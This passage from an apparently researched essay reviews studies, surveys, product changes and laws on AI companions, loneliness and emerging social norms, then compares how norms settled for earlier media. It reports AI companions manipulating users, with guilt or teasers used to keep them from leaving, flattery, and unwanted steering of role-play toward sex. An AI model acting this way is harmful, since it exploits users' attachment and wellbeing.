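Results were mixed across the four measures. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Advice about personal conversations would therefore depend on whether loneliness or dependence matters more. The differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.06 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

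Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage shrank or disappeared among those who talked longest. Across the trial, loneliness fell slightly and so did time spent with other people. We can't confidently attribute either change to the chatbots, because Fang and colleagues had no group that went without one, and they note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

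The most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked more. Participants typically spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 28, so the trial is also weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

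Unhealthy use can be defined without counting minutes. For video games, the World Health Organization's diagnosis depends on loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, recommend much the same test for AI companions. For teenagers, they think the main question is whether the companion supplements human support or displaces sleep, schoolwork and friends.

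### Relief in the short run

Talking to an AI companion seems to make lonely people feel better for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2026 in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, in these experiments, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, though it also appeared in a week-long study. De Freitas and colleagues attribute it mainly to "feeling heard".

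Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues ran a two-week trial with nearly 300 first-semester university students. One group texted daily with a randomly chosen first-year student, another chatted with an AI companion designed to be warm and supportive, and a control group wrote one sentence a day about their lives. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026).

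The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. De Freitas's group mostly measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li's group compared loneliness at the beginning and end of two weeks. A chat could lift someone's mood every evening without changing how lonely their life is. The human texters in Li's trial also had the advantage of having met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend to meet for lunch, an advantage that would remain even if the chatbot improved.

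Some companion apps may be better for their users than others. In a six-week study, college students assigned an app designed for wellbeing improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students given no app. Some of the gain may have come from taking part in an activity rather than from the app itself.

### What happens over a year

Longer studies mostly find that heavier use of companions goes with loneliness. In a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier, and lonelier people later used them more. This account comes from *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen 2026), a page by the maker of a rival kind of app, and it matches a study that Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn published in *Psychological Science* in 2026. The results fit a vicious circle, but a third cause, such as a move to a new city, could also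 raise both loneliness and chatbot use.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. The heaviest users at the start were more likely to continue, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

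Zhang and colleagues found that how much people used Character.AI at the start of the study did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, but people still using it heavily at that point tended to have lower wellbeing. Time spent with people in person accounted for most of this link, so they think companions harm users mainly by displacing human company. That may be right, but they measured chatbot use, human company and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. The results would look the same if people who became depressed saw fewer friends and therefore talked more to their chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the follow-up survey.

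An earlier paper with the same lead author, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in their companions, especially those with few people to talk to, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). Confiding usually brings human friends closer. But people in distress have more to confide, so the finding doesn't show that confiding in a companion lowered users' wellbeing.

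The same caution applies to surveys of young people. The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in distress reported poorer mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether the AI use or the poorer mental health came first. Gallup's researchers made the same point about their finding that young people with AI companions were lonelier. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the influence probably runs both ways.

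The effect of AI companions may also differ from person to person. In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore argued that well-connected people can use a companion for practice while isolated people use it as a replacement, so companions could widen social inequality (described in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide*, 2026). *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. This would explain why studies of average users find such small effects. But 30 interviews with people in AI romances can't show how common each outcome is, and the Singapore argument still has to be tested in a trial that compares isolated and well-connected users.

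### What happens when people stop

The strongest causal evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who took AI away instead of introducing it. In early summer 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

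Loneliness fell more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by about 10% of a standard deviation. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported by others. Their working hours, mood and general wellbeing didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was about 16% of a standard deviation.

These people mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, not company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations collected. Some said that during the experiment they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that AI assistants reduce contact by taking over the small requests that give people a reason to talk. If so, ChatGPT may make people a little lonelier even if they have never thought of it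 as a friend.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and people who expect a break to help may report that it did. Only 74% of the one-day group finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group, though adjusting for this gave a similar result. All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which rules out the most attached users. The effect is credible enough to take seriously, but it is small for most people, and 42% of the two-week group's written comments described little or no change in their social lives.

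### Teenagers' own accounts

The randomised trials described here studied adults and university students, so evidence about younger users comes from surveys and from what they write. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities. An AI classifier judged 3,930 of these to be by people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers analysed quotations from them. Nobody checked the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the classifier labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

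Users wrote that their companions gave them comfort, a place to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations. They also described losing friends and sleep, falling behind at school, and finding it hard to stop. Some companions had steered a role-play towards romance or sex that the user didn't want. Users described it as a loss when a company changed its model or the service went down.

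Some users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial. The posts can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and teenagers who use chatbots casually have little reason to post.

Attachment can also develop quickly. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already had AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot. From the third week, the way participants saw the chatbot began to resemble the way they saw their own companions. Newcomers might take longer, since these experienced users may have brought their expectations with them.

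### Which rules the evidence supports

The best-supported rule is that a chatbot shouldn't replace time with other people. Zhao and colleagues provide randomised evidence for it, and the year-long study of Character.AI users is consistent with it. Critics in the 1920s predicted a similar harm from the telephone and were mostly wrong, but telephone calls, unlike chatbots, connect people with each other. The rule is hard to follow because few people notice the conversations they miss.

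There is much less evidence for a daily limit in minutes than for an occasional break of a week or two, and the evidence for a break comes from one trial. Heavier use went with worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but participants chose how long they talked, so heavier use may not have caused them. In Zhao's trial, people who had spent more time on AI each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users. Those who had held an account for longer gained more, which suggests that habits formed over months matter more than daily time.

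A rule against confiding in chatbots would go too far. The evidence that people who confide in them are worse off is only correlational, and De Freitas's experiments suggest that the relief comes from feeling heard. It seems reasonable to talk to a chatbot on a bad night, as long as one doesn't expect it to cure loneliness, though someone who could do either would probably do better to text a near-stranger.

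None of these studies can support a particular minimum age for children. A rule that nobody under 16 or 18 should have a companion would rest on caution, like the American paediatricians' 1999 advice against television for under-twos. Caution may be justified, given what the teenagers on Reddit described, but parents should know that it is the reason for the rule.

Most of the people who grieved for their AI companions already knew that the companions weren't people. Media literacy lessons may therefore teach users more by helping them notice how a chatbot flatters them than by reminding them that it isn't a person. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their companion sometimes agreed with them too much, and 20% had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy way.

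## AI companions: the customs, product limits and laws so far

People who start a romance with a chatbot have to make up their own rules on matters where human dating already has them, such as loyalty and how soon to mention marriage. In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic and most with ChatGPT. The participants were aged 21 to 34 and lived on four continents, though Zhang and Xie found them through Chinese social media.

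The participants had no shared idea of what was proper. Some didn't know whether it was acceptable to have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time, and most had no clear sense of their AI relationship's future. One woman role-played a date in which a stranger approached, and her companion chatted happily with the stranger. This hurt her because she thought a partner should be loyal, but she also suspected that she had set the companion up too vaguely. Another participant felt odd about talking to ChatGPT while having good friends.

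Zhang and Xie call this a "normative vacuum". Their interviewers steered the conversation towards moments of doubt and spoke to 25 people, so the study can't show how common such doubt is. The participants' responses to it are more informative. Several went to online forums, where people mostly swapped technical advice, such as how to reword a prompt, what an update had changed and which topics the filter would block. This helped them quickly find out why the companion had behaved strangely, but didn't help them decide whether they should mind.

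The larger AI companion forums have rules of their own. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members, and included a small survey and 13 interviews. People in these communities objected to the word "user", which they felt belittled their relationships. Some survey questions raised concerns because they seemed to imply that AI is conscious, so the researchers left them out of the versions they posted in two of the forums. These norms cover how members talk about companions, but not how much time with one is too much.

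### What other people think

Outsiders are more certain, and mostly disapprove. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026.

| Effect on people who use chatbots for support | With loneliness | With depression | With stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmful | 39% | 36% | 29% |
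| Mostly helpful | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

In a Pew survey, twice as many people thought chatbots hurt the lonely as thought they help, but neither view had a majority. Among adults under 30, 49% expected harm to lonely users, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The older group's figure was lower because 40% of them weren't sure. Among those who took a side, older people chose "hurt" about three times as often as "help", while the young did so about twice as often. Asian adults were the only group more likely to expect help (37%) than harm (25%), though Pew interviewed them only in English.

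People can believe something is harmful without having a rule against it. Most people think working every weekend is bad for you, but few would reproach a friend for it. The surveys on romance come closer to measuring a rule, because their questions are about what one person owes another.

| Survey | What the AI did or was | Share who call it cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Talker Research, 2,000 US adults, July 2026 | Someone to flirt with | 24% |
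| Kinsey Institute, 2,000 US singles, 2025 | Someone to form a romantic bond with | 29% |
| Same | Someone to sext with | about 33% |
| AI Girlfriend Coach, 1,709 US adults, 2026 | A romantic or sexual partner | 50.5% |

*What Infidelity Looks Like In Modern Relationships* (Mendelson, 2025) describes the Kinsey study, which the sex research institute ran with a dating advice website, and VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI* adds the figure for romantic bonds. The highest figure, 50.5%, comes from AI Girlfriend Coach (2026), a commercial site that benefits from publicity, and it combines two answers. In that survey, 33.4% of respondents said that any romantic or sexual interaction with an AI is cheating, and another 17.1% said that it becomes cheating once the partner grows attached. The 33.4% is almost the same as Kinsey's figure for sexting an AI. About a third of Americans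 therefore seem to hold the strict view, and a bare majority appears only when a question also covers attachment. By comparison, 72% of the singles in the Kinsey study said that sexting another human is cheating.

In Talker Research's survey, the youngest group, Generation Z, was the most likely both to flirt with AI and to object to it. Of that group, 27% had had romantic or sexual chats with an AI, and 36% called such flirting a dealbreaker. Fike (2026), in *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals*, asks whether this is hypocrisy or a generation negotiating its rules in public. It need not be hypocrisy, because the two shares add up to 63% and it is possible that nobody belongs to both groups. In the dinner-table figures, by contrast, the people who agreed with the rule and the people who broke it had to overlap.

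Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* reports a survey of about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in the spring of 2026. Two in five said they would refuse to date someone who uses a companion app, while the other three in five didn't rule it out. Among women aged 18 to 24, 51% said they would refuse. Match Group owns dating apps, so it gains if people think of chatbots as a poor substitute for dates.

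In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 92% of adults said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner themselves. This figure looks stronger but is weaker evidence of a norm, because it reflects personal taste. People can have no wish for an AI partner without thinking that nobody should have one.

### Keeping it from a partner

Many young Americans who use romantic chatbots hide it from their real partners, as we would expect if they anticipated disapproval. For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. A survey company chose them to match national quotas for sex, region and race, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. About one in seven regularly talked to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. Of these regular users, 30% said their real partner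 knew nothing about it, 11% said the partner was somewhat aware and 14% said the partner was mostly aware, so 55% hid some or all of it. For 69%, it was somewhat or extremely important that the partner never learn the full extent.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 55% of users were hiding something, up to 45% had partners who knew everything, which would be nearly two-thirds of the users whose partners knew anything. But when Willoughby and colleagues asked users whose partners knew about their use, only 28% said the partner knew about more than half of it. Some respondents must have read the questions differently, answered carelessly, or counted a partner as "aware" who had merely heard about the app. The true rate of concealment could well be higher than 55%.

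The publishers, an institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, exist partly to promote marriage, and the report calls AI romance "counterfeit". It finds that users have less stable relationships, but Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the AI use or the instability came first. The figures on secrecy don't depend on that order, but people also hide pornography, debts and cigarettes. Since 13% of all those surveyed often role-played romantically or sexually with an AI, some of the secrecy must be about sex rather than AI.

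### Stigma or norm?

These reactions may be stigma, which marks a kind of person, rather than an emerging norm of healthy use, which would guide what people do. Match Group's result looks like stigma because its singles would turn someone down for using a companion app at all, for any length of time. The shame that Zhang and Xie's participants felt also looks like stigma. Neither finding gives users an idea of what acceptable use would be, other than no use.

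The answers about cheating are more like a norm. Couples already have a rule about fidelity, backed by real sanctions, and a third of people extend it to chatbots. Users who hide a companion evidently expect disapproval, which is half of what Bicchieri's definition requires. The other half is expecting others to comply, which hardly anybody can do because the behaviour is private and users conceal it. Stigma therefore makes it harder for a norm to form. Couples can't see how other couples deal with chatbots the way they can see how other diners treat their phones in a restaurant.

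Published advice so far gives couples no shared limits to start from. A sex therapist quoted by AARP, the American organisation for older people, says there is no universal rule on what counts as cheating with an AI, so each couple needs its own agreement. Mendelson gives much the same advice, which is sensible and may become a norm of its own (tell your partner and agree on limits).

My reading is that most of this is stigma, with one genuine candidate for a norm inside it, the extension of fidelity to AI.

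### Limits built into the products

Companies can change users' behaviour much faster than custom can. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a cap of two hours a day. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. Parents were suing the company at the time, including the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself.

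The closure applies only to users whom Character.AI identifies as minors. Those teenagers can still use a general chatbot, as most people who want company from AI already do. Australia's age checks on social media are the closest test of whether such systems identify children, and most children there kept their accounts.

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT, which ask people in long sessions whether it is a good time to stop. In September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, it added parental controls. A parent can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and switch off features such as memory and voice. The teenager has to agree to link accounts and can later unlink them, though the parent then gets a notice. Such controls work for families who already talk about the subject but don't help parents who are unaware of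 it, and the history of the V-chip suggests that many parents who know about a control never set it up.

Limits can also loosen again. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for adults who had verified their age. It abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly because of worries about attachment and about companies' power over intimate conversations, according to Lee and colleagues. Users who relied on the product's limits to judge what is healthy would have had to revise their view twice in six months.

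Company decisions affect adults who are already attached to an AI companion more than other people's opinions do. Lee and colleagues' participants found platform changes more disruptive than community norms, their social circles or public opinion. Their steering strategies, as the researchers call them, included writing standing instructions to restore the companion's personality and moving it to another company's chatbot. One of Zhang and Xie's participants similarly worked out what set off a content filter and avoided those topics. Another said that the unpredictable blocking made ChatGPT feel like an unsafe place to confide. The filters changed what these people typed, but there is little sign that they changed anyone's view of what was good for them.

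Reminders that a companion isn't human probably help this group even less. One participant knew that an algorithm had produced the words and was still moved to tears by them.

The same products also encourage people to keep using them, and a break reminder is unlikely to counteract that. One man told Zhang and Xie about an app whose "girlfriend" confessed an attraction to him after a few sentences, which he took as a way to sell a subscription. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes to companions on six popular apps and found that in more than a third of them, the companion tried to keep the person there, for example with guilt or a teaser.

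### Laws

New York passed the first American law aimed specifically at AI companions in May 2025, as part of the state budget. The law mainly requires companies to tell people that the companion is not human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line (WSKG, 2025). It took effect in November 2025. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

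California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, has similar core requirements and adds protections for minors. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The main duties began on 1 January 2026, and annual reports to the state start in July 2027.

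Other states passed narrower laws in 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* lists laws in Maine and Utah against passing chatbots off as people, laws in Nevada and Utah on chatbots in mental health care, and an Illinois ban on AI talking directly to therapy clients.

Several of these measures interrupt the user at intervals, which is the closest they come to saying how long is too long.

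| Measure | Who gets a reminder | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | everyone | every 3 hours | in force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | known minors | every 3 hours | in force since January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | everyone | after 2 hours without a pause | published as a draft in December 2025 |
| GUARD Act (US Congress) | everyone | every 30 minutes | not law |

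The intervals between reminders look arbitrary, and three hours is very long. Hardly anyone in the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI would have seen a three-hour reminder, and most children who use AI would not either. Even a teenager who talks to a companion from 11 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. would not see one.

In September 2026 California went further with legislation that makes chatbot developers assess the risks their models pose to children, show what they did to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). SB 1119, signed the same month, also includes time limits for minors, the news site CalMatters reported. It is the first of these state laws to limit how long minors use chatbots rather than only interrupt their use. It may have the same weakness as China's limits on video games, since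 a limit on one chatbot doesn't cover the time a child spends on another.

New York's second law, S9051B, regulates how the companion behaves. It was introduced on 27 January 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026), and the Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with anyone under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the companion may not suggest that it is human, claim to have a personal relationship with the child or act as an authority figure, present statements as its own opinions, make emotional appeals, or flatter. ABC News adds that it may not produce sexually explicit material or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The attorney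 general can sue for damages and seek to have the chatbot shut down and its data destroyed. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* notes that the bill requires age verification, and that lawmakers also passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys.

This list is unusual compared with the rules for older media. Conduct books taught women how to read, and Bell's advertisements taught callers how to speak, but S9051B regulates the chatbot's behavior rather than the child's. That spares a 12-year-old from having to resist flattery, and it could make a companion less absorbing without a time limit. The bill will be hard to enforce, however. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows such bills, told ABC News that several categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. If a girl shows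 a chatbot two drawings and asks which is better, picking one would be offering an opinion, and praising both might be flattery.

The strictest proposal is the federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to verify the age of all users, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. It has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. In late October 2026, ABC News still described Congress as doing little about AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so some of their laws may face challenges. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

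China's internet regulator drafted more paternal rules. Companies would have to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship, and guardians could block particular characters and limit how long minors use the service. A company that monitors users closely enough to notice dependence also learns a lot about their private lives, which Americans would probably tolerate less.

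### The four dates

Two rules have developed far enough that we can date them. One is that children shouldn't have AI companions, or should have only restricted ones. The other is that a person with a partner shouldn't have a romance with an AI without the partner's knowledge.

| Date | Children | Years since mass reach | Couples | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | 2025 at the latest | 0 | 2026, on a broad definition | 0 |
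| First rule | April 2025 | 0 | 2025 | 1 before |
| Majority agreement | unknown | unknown | not yet | more than 0 |
| Settled practice | not yet | more than 1 | not yet | more than 0 |

The first rule for children dates from April 2025, when Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 should use companion apps. New York's legislature acted within weeks. The Assembly's unanimous vote a year later suggests wide agreement, but it concerned what companies may do, and parents could support that without keeping their own children off chatbots. Practice is far from settled, since most American teenagers have tried an AI companion.

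For couples, the mass reach date covers every kind of companion use, including amusement. AI romance is much rarer, so the date in the second column may be too early. The first rule is the advice to agree on limits with one's partner, which Mendelson was already giving in August 2025. In the best-known surveys, between a quarter and a third of people see an AI romance as cheating, and more than half of the young people who have one hide at least part of it. More people might agree that a partner should be told, whether or not it counts as cheating, but the pollsters didn't ask.

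## How long each case took and why they differ

The two rules now forming around AI companions are too new to show how long settling takes. In the table, the entries after the year of mass reach are given in years since that year.

| Rule | Mass reach | First rule | Majority agreement | Settled practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: read them, but choose with care | 1770–1790 | from 150 before to 10 after | 25–60 | 85–130 |
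| Telephone: social calls are fine, with basic manners | about 1910 | about 10 before | 10–20 | 20–30 |
| Radio: parents choose what children hear | about 1928 | 5 | unknown | more than 22, unfinished |
| Television: parents limit hours and choose programmes | 1950 | from 1 before to 8 after | 57 or fewer | more than 59, unfinished |
| Video games: shops and parents follow age ratings | about 1982 | 11 | 24 or fewer | 24–26 |
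| Video games: parents limit hours | about 1982 | 8 or fewer | 43 or fewer | 44 or more, unfinished |
| Phones: no texting at the wheel | about 2006 | 1 | 3 | 13 or fewer |
| Phones: none in class | about 2011 | 2 or more before | 13 or fewer | more than 15, unfinished |
| Phones: none at family dinner | 2011 or earlier | not dated | about 3 | more than 15, unfinished |
| Social media: none before a set age | about 2006 | 8 before (age 13), 18 (age 16) | 18 or fewer | more than 20, unfinished |

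The novel readers are British and nearly everyone else is American, though the majority for a social media age limit is Australian.

### Reading the table

In every row with a date for the first advice, someone had published a rule within about eleven years of mass reach, and often before it. Most of the figures for majority agreement are upper limits, because they use the date of the first poll. But most Americans agreed about texting at the wheel and phones at dinner within about three years, so opinion can form quickly.

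The long delay comes after people agree on a norm. Americans agreed by 2014 that people shouldn't use phones at dinner, but many parents still do. British magazines had accepted novels by about 1830, but people kept arguing about them for at least another forty years.

Six of the ten rules have not yet settled, so averaging the times for the four that have would give much too short an estimate.

Two of those four are permissions. People stopped objecting to novels and to friendly telephone calls, and the rules urging restraint failed. If we dated a stricter telephone rule, such as not calling people when they are busy, that case might well be unfinished too. The two settled rules that restrain people cover texting while driving and selling mature-rated games to children. Police enforce the first, and retailers checked by undercover shoppers enforce the second.

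Media that spread faster did not develop norms faster. The telephone took 34 years to reach a quarter of American homes and television took about four, yet the telephone's norm settled within thirty years of that point and television's was still unsettled after 59. Part of this difference comes from starting the count at a quarter of homes. By 1910 subscribers had been using the telephone for a generation, whereas few television owners in 1950 had had a set for more than a year or two. Counted from each medium's launch, the telephone's norm took 54 to 64 years, the game ratings took about 35, and television's norm was still unsettled after more than sixty. That count shows no sign of a link between how fast media spread and how fast norms settled either, though the table covers too few media to rule out a weak one.

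No rule about total time spent on a medium has settled. Of the cases still unsettled, the limits on television and gaming hours have run longest. The older warnings against too much novel reading and long telephone calls disappeared. Apart from the social media age limit, the other seven rules concern where people use a medium or what they use it for, and four of them have settled.

A narrow rule is easier to follow than a limit on total time because breaking it is a single event, such as using a handheld phone while driving. Other people can't see a user's total time, and users estimate it badly. Experts have also kept changing the recommended number of hours. However, part of the contrast may be due to measurement. If every family set its own sensible limit, a norm of limiting hours would exist, but a survey designed to find one shared number would miss it.

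### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn offered the best-known general explanation in 1922. He argued that in modern times, material things such as machines and houses usually change first, and the customs, laws and beliefs that help people live with them catch up later. He called this delay cultural lag.

Ogburn's most detailed example was industrial accidents. Under the old American law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker was at fault. Ogburn estimated that accidents killed about 3,500 men in American industry, transport and trade in 1870. States began passing lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910. He concluded that the law had lagged by about half a century, from some time between 1850 and 1870 until about 1915.

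The half-century delay that Ogburn described is similar to those in the table, and some of his reasons for it fit media well. He observed that often only one group feels the need for a change that a whole society has to make. Injured workers felt such a need, as did the Scarsdale mothers who disliked evening radio. He also thought that a custom changes slowly when it serves other purposes. For example, parents who worried about television also relied on it to keep their children quiet.

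But the theory doesn't predict how long a lag will be, and it fits a lag of three years as well as one of 130. Germany had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884, a generation before most American states, though its factories used much the same kind of machinery. The length of the delay must therefore have depended heavily on politics.

It is also hard to say when a society is late. Ogburn could estimate the number of dead workers, and few people now doubt that compensation was an improvement. But nobody can show that families in 1975 were behind on television, because nobody knows the right number of hours. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds the hypothesis scientifically and theoretically unsound, partly because it presumes that the parts of a culture fit together and that change is progress. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the hypothesis's history,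 argues that it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Ogburn himself acknowledged that not every proposed reform is an improvement, and that the start and end of a lag are often matters of opinion.

For media, then, cultural lag is a fair name for the delay but a poor explanation of its length.

### Waiting for a new generation

Perhaps norms settle when people who grew up with a medium replace those who didn't. We can calculate how fast this cohort replacement works.

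Suppose that 80% of people who grew up with a medium accept a rule, that 30% of older people do, and that nobody ever changes their mind. Each year about 1.5% of adults die and about as many young people turn 18. Support then rises each year by

1.5% × (80 − 30) = 0.75 percentage points.

If all adults belong to the older group at the start, support begins at 30%. It passes 50% after about 27 years (20 ÷ 0.75) and reaches 80% after about 67 years, when the last of the older group has died. Support rises much more slowly if the gap between the generations is smaller. If 60% of the young and 40% of the old accept the rule, support rises by 0.3 points a year and takes 33 years to get from 40% to 50%.

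By the same calculation, support for a rule could rise by only 1.5 percentage points a year from population turnover, even if every newcomer accepted the rule and everyone who died had rejected it. Any faster rise means that some people changed their minds.

Smoking is a good test because the pollster Gallup asked Americans the same question for 18 years. Moore (2005), in *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places*, reports that the share who wanted to ban smoking in restaurants rose from 17% in 1987 to 54% in 2005, or about two points a year. Cohort replacement could account for at most 27 of those 37 points, and for only 13 or 14 using the 80% and 30% figures. Many Americans must therefore have changed their minds.

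Cohort replacement fits novels better than it fits the other media. The British middle class took 25 to 60 years to accept novels, which is about what the calculation gives. But no one polled readers by age, and Walter Scott's popularity also explains the dates.

Generational replacement can also weaken a rule. It strengthens one only if the young are stricter than the old, and with media they often aren't. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 88% of Americans aged 65 and over objected to phones at family dinner, but only 54% of those under 30 did. Overall support was 71%. If both groups kept their views, and later newcomers shared those of today's young adults, support would fall by about half a point a year, and the rule would lose its majority in about forty years. Television norms also loosened this way, as parents who had grown up with television put more sets in their children's bedrooms.

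### Tipping points

A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention much faster than one generation replaces another. According to theories of critical mass, such a group has little effect until it reaches a certain size, after which almost everyone else switches. Estimates of that size have ranged from 10% to 40% of the population.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired group members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answers and did not know the group's size.

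Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept pushing a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the other players switched. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

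In a simple model that explains this well, each player remembers about the last dozen encounters and picks the name that would have earned the most in them. The model correctly predicted 80% of the players' choices. It implies that when people have longer memories, a larger minority is needed to change the convention, though always well below half. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal.

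The players had no attachment to the old name and wanted only to match their partner. Telephone users were in a similar position when they came to say "hello", since a greeting works best when everybody uses the same one. A rule about phones at dinner is less similar, because people are tempted to break it even when others keep it. A rule about television hours is very different, because a family gains little from watching for as long as the neighbours do.

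Tipping is most likely to matter on social media, because each teenager's reason for staying depends on how many others stay. The parents whose smartphone pledge takes effect only once ten families sign are relying on a similar idea. Ten families would be only a tenth of a school year of 100, but their children may need just a few friends without phones, not a majority of the year. Nobody has yet shown that a quarter of a real school can tip the rest.

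Historical cases can't easily settle whether tipping happened, because almost any quick change can be called a tipping point afterward. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, used a laboratory experiment because records of sudden social change don't let researchers identify which models would have predicted it. Gallup's restaurant question is one of the few series long enough to check, and it shows no sudden jump near the end. Support was 28% in 1991, 38% in 1994, 40% in 1999, 47% in 2000, 45% in 2003 and 54% in 2005.

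### Who can see, and what keeps changing

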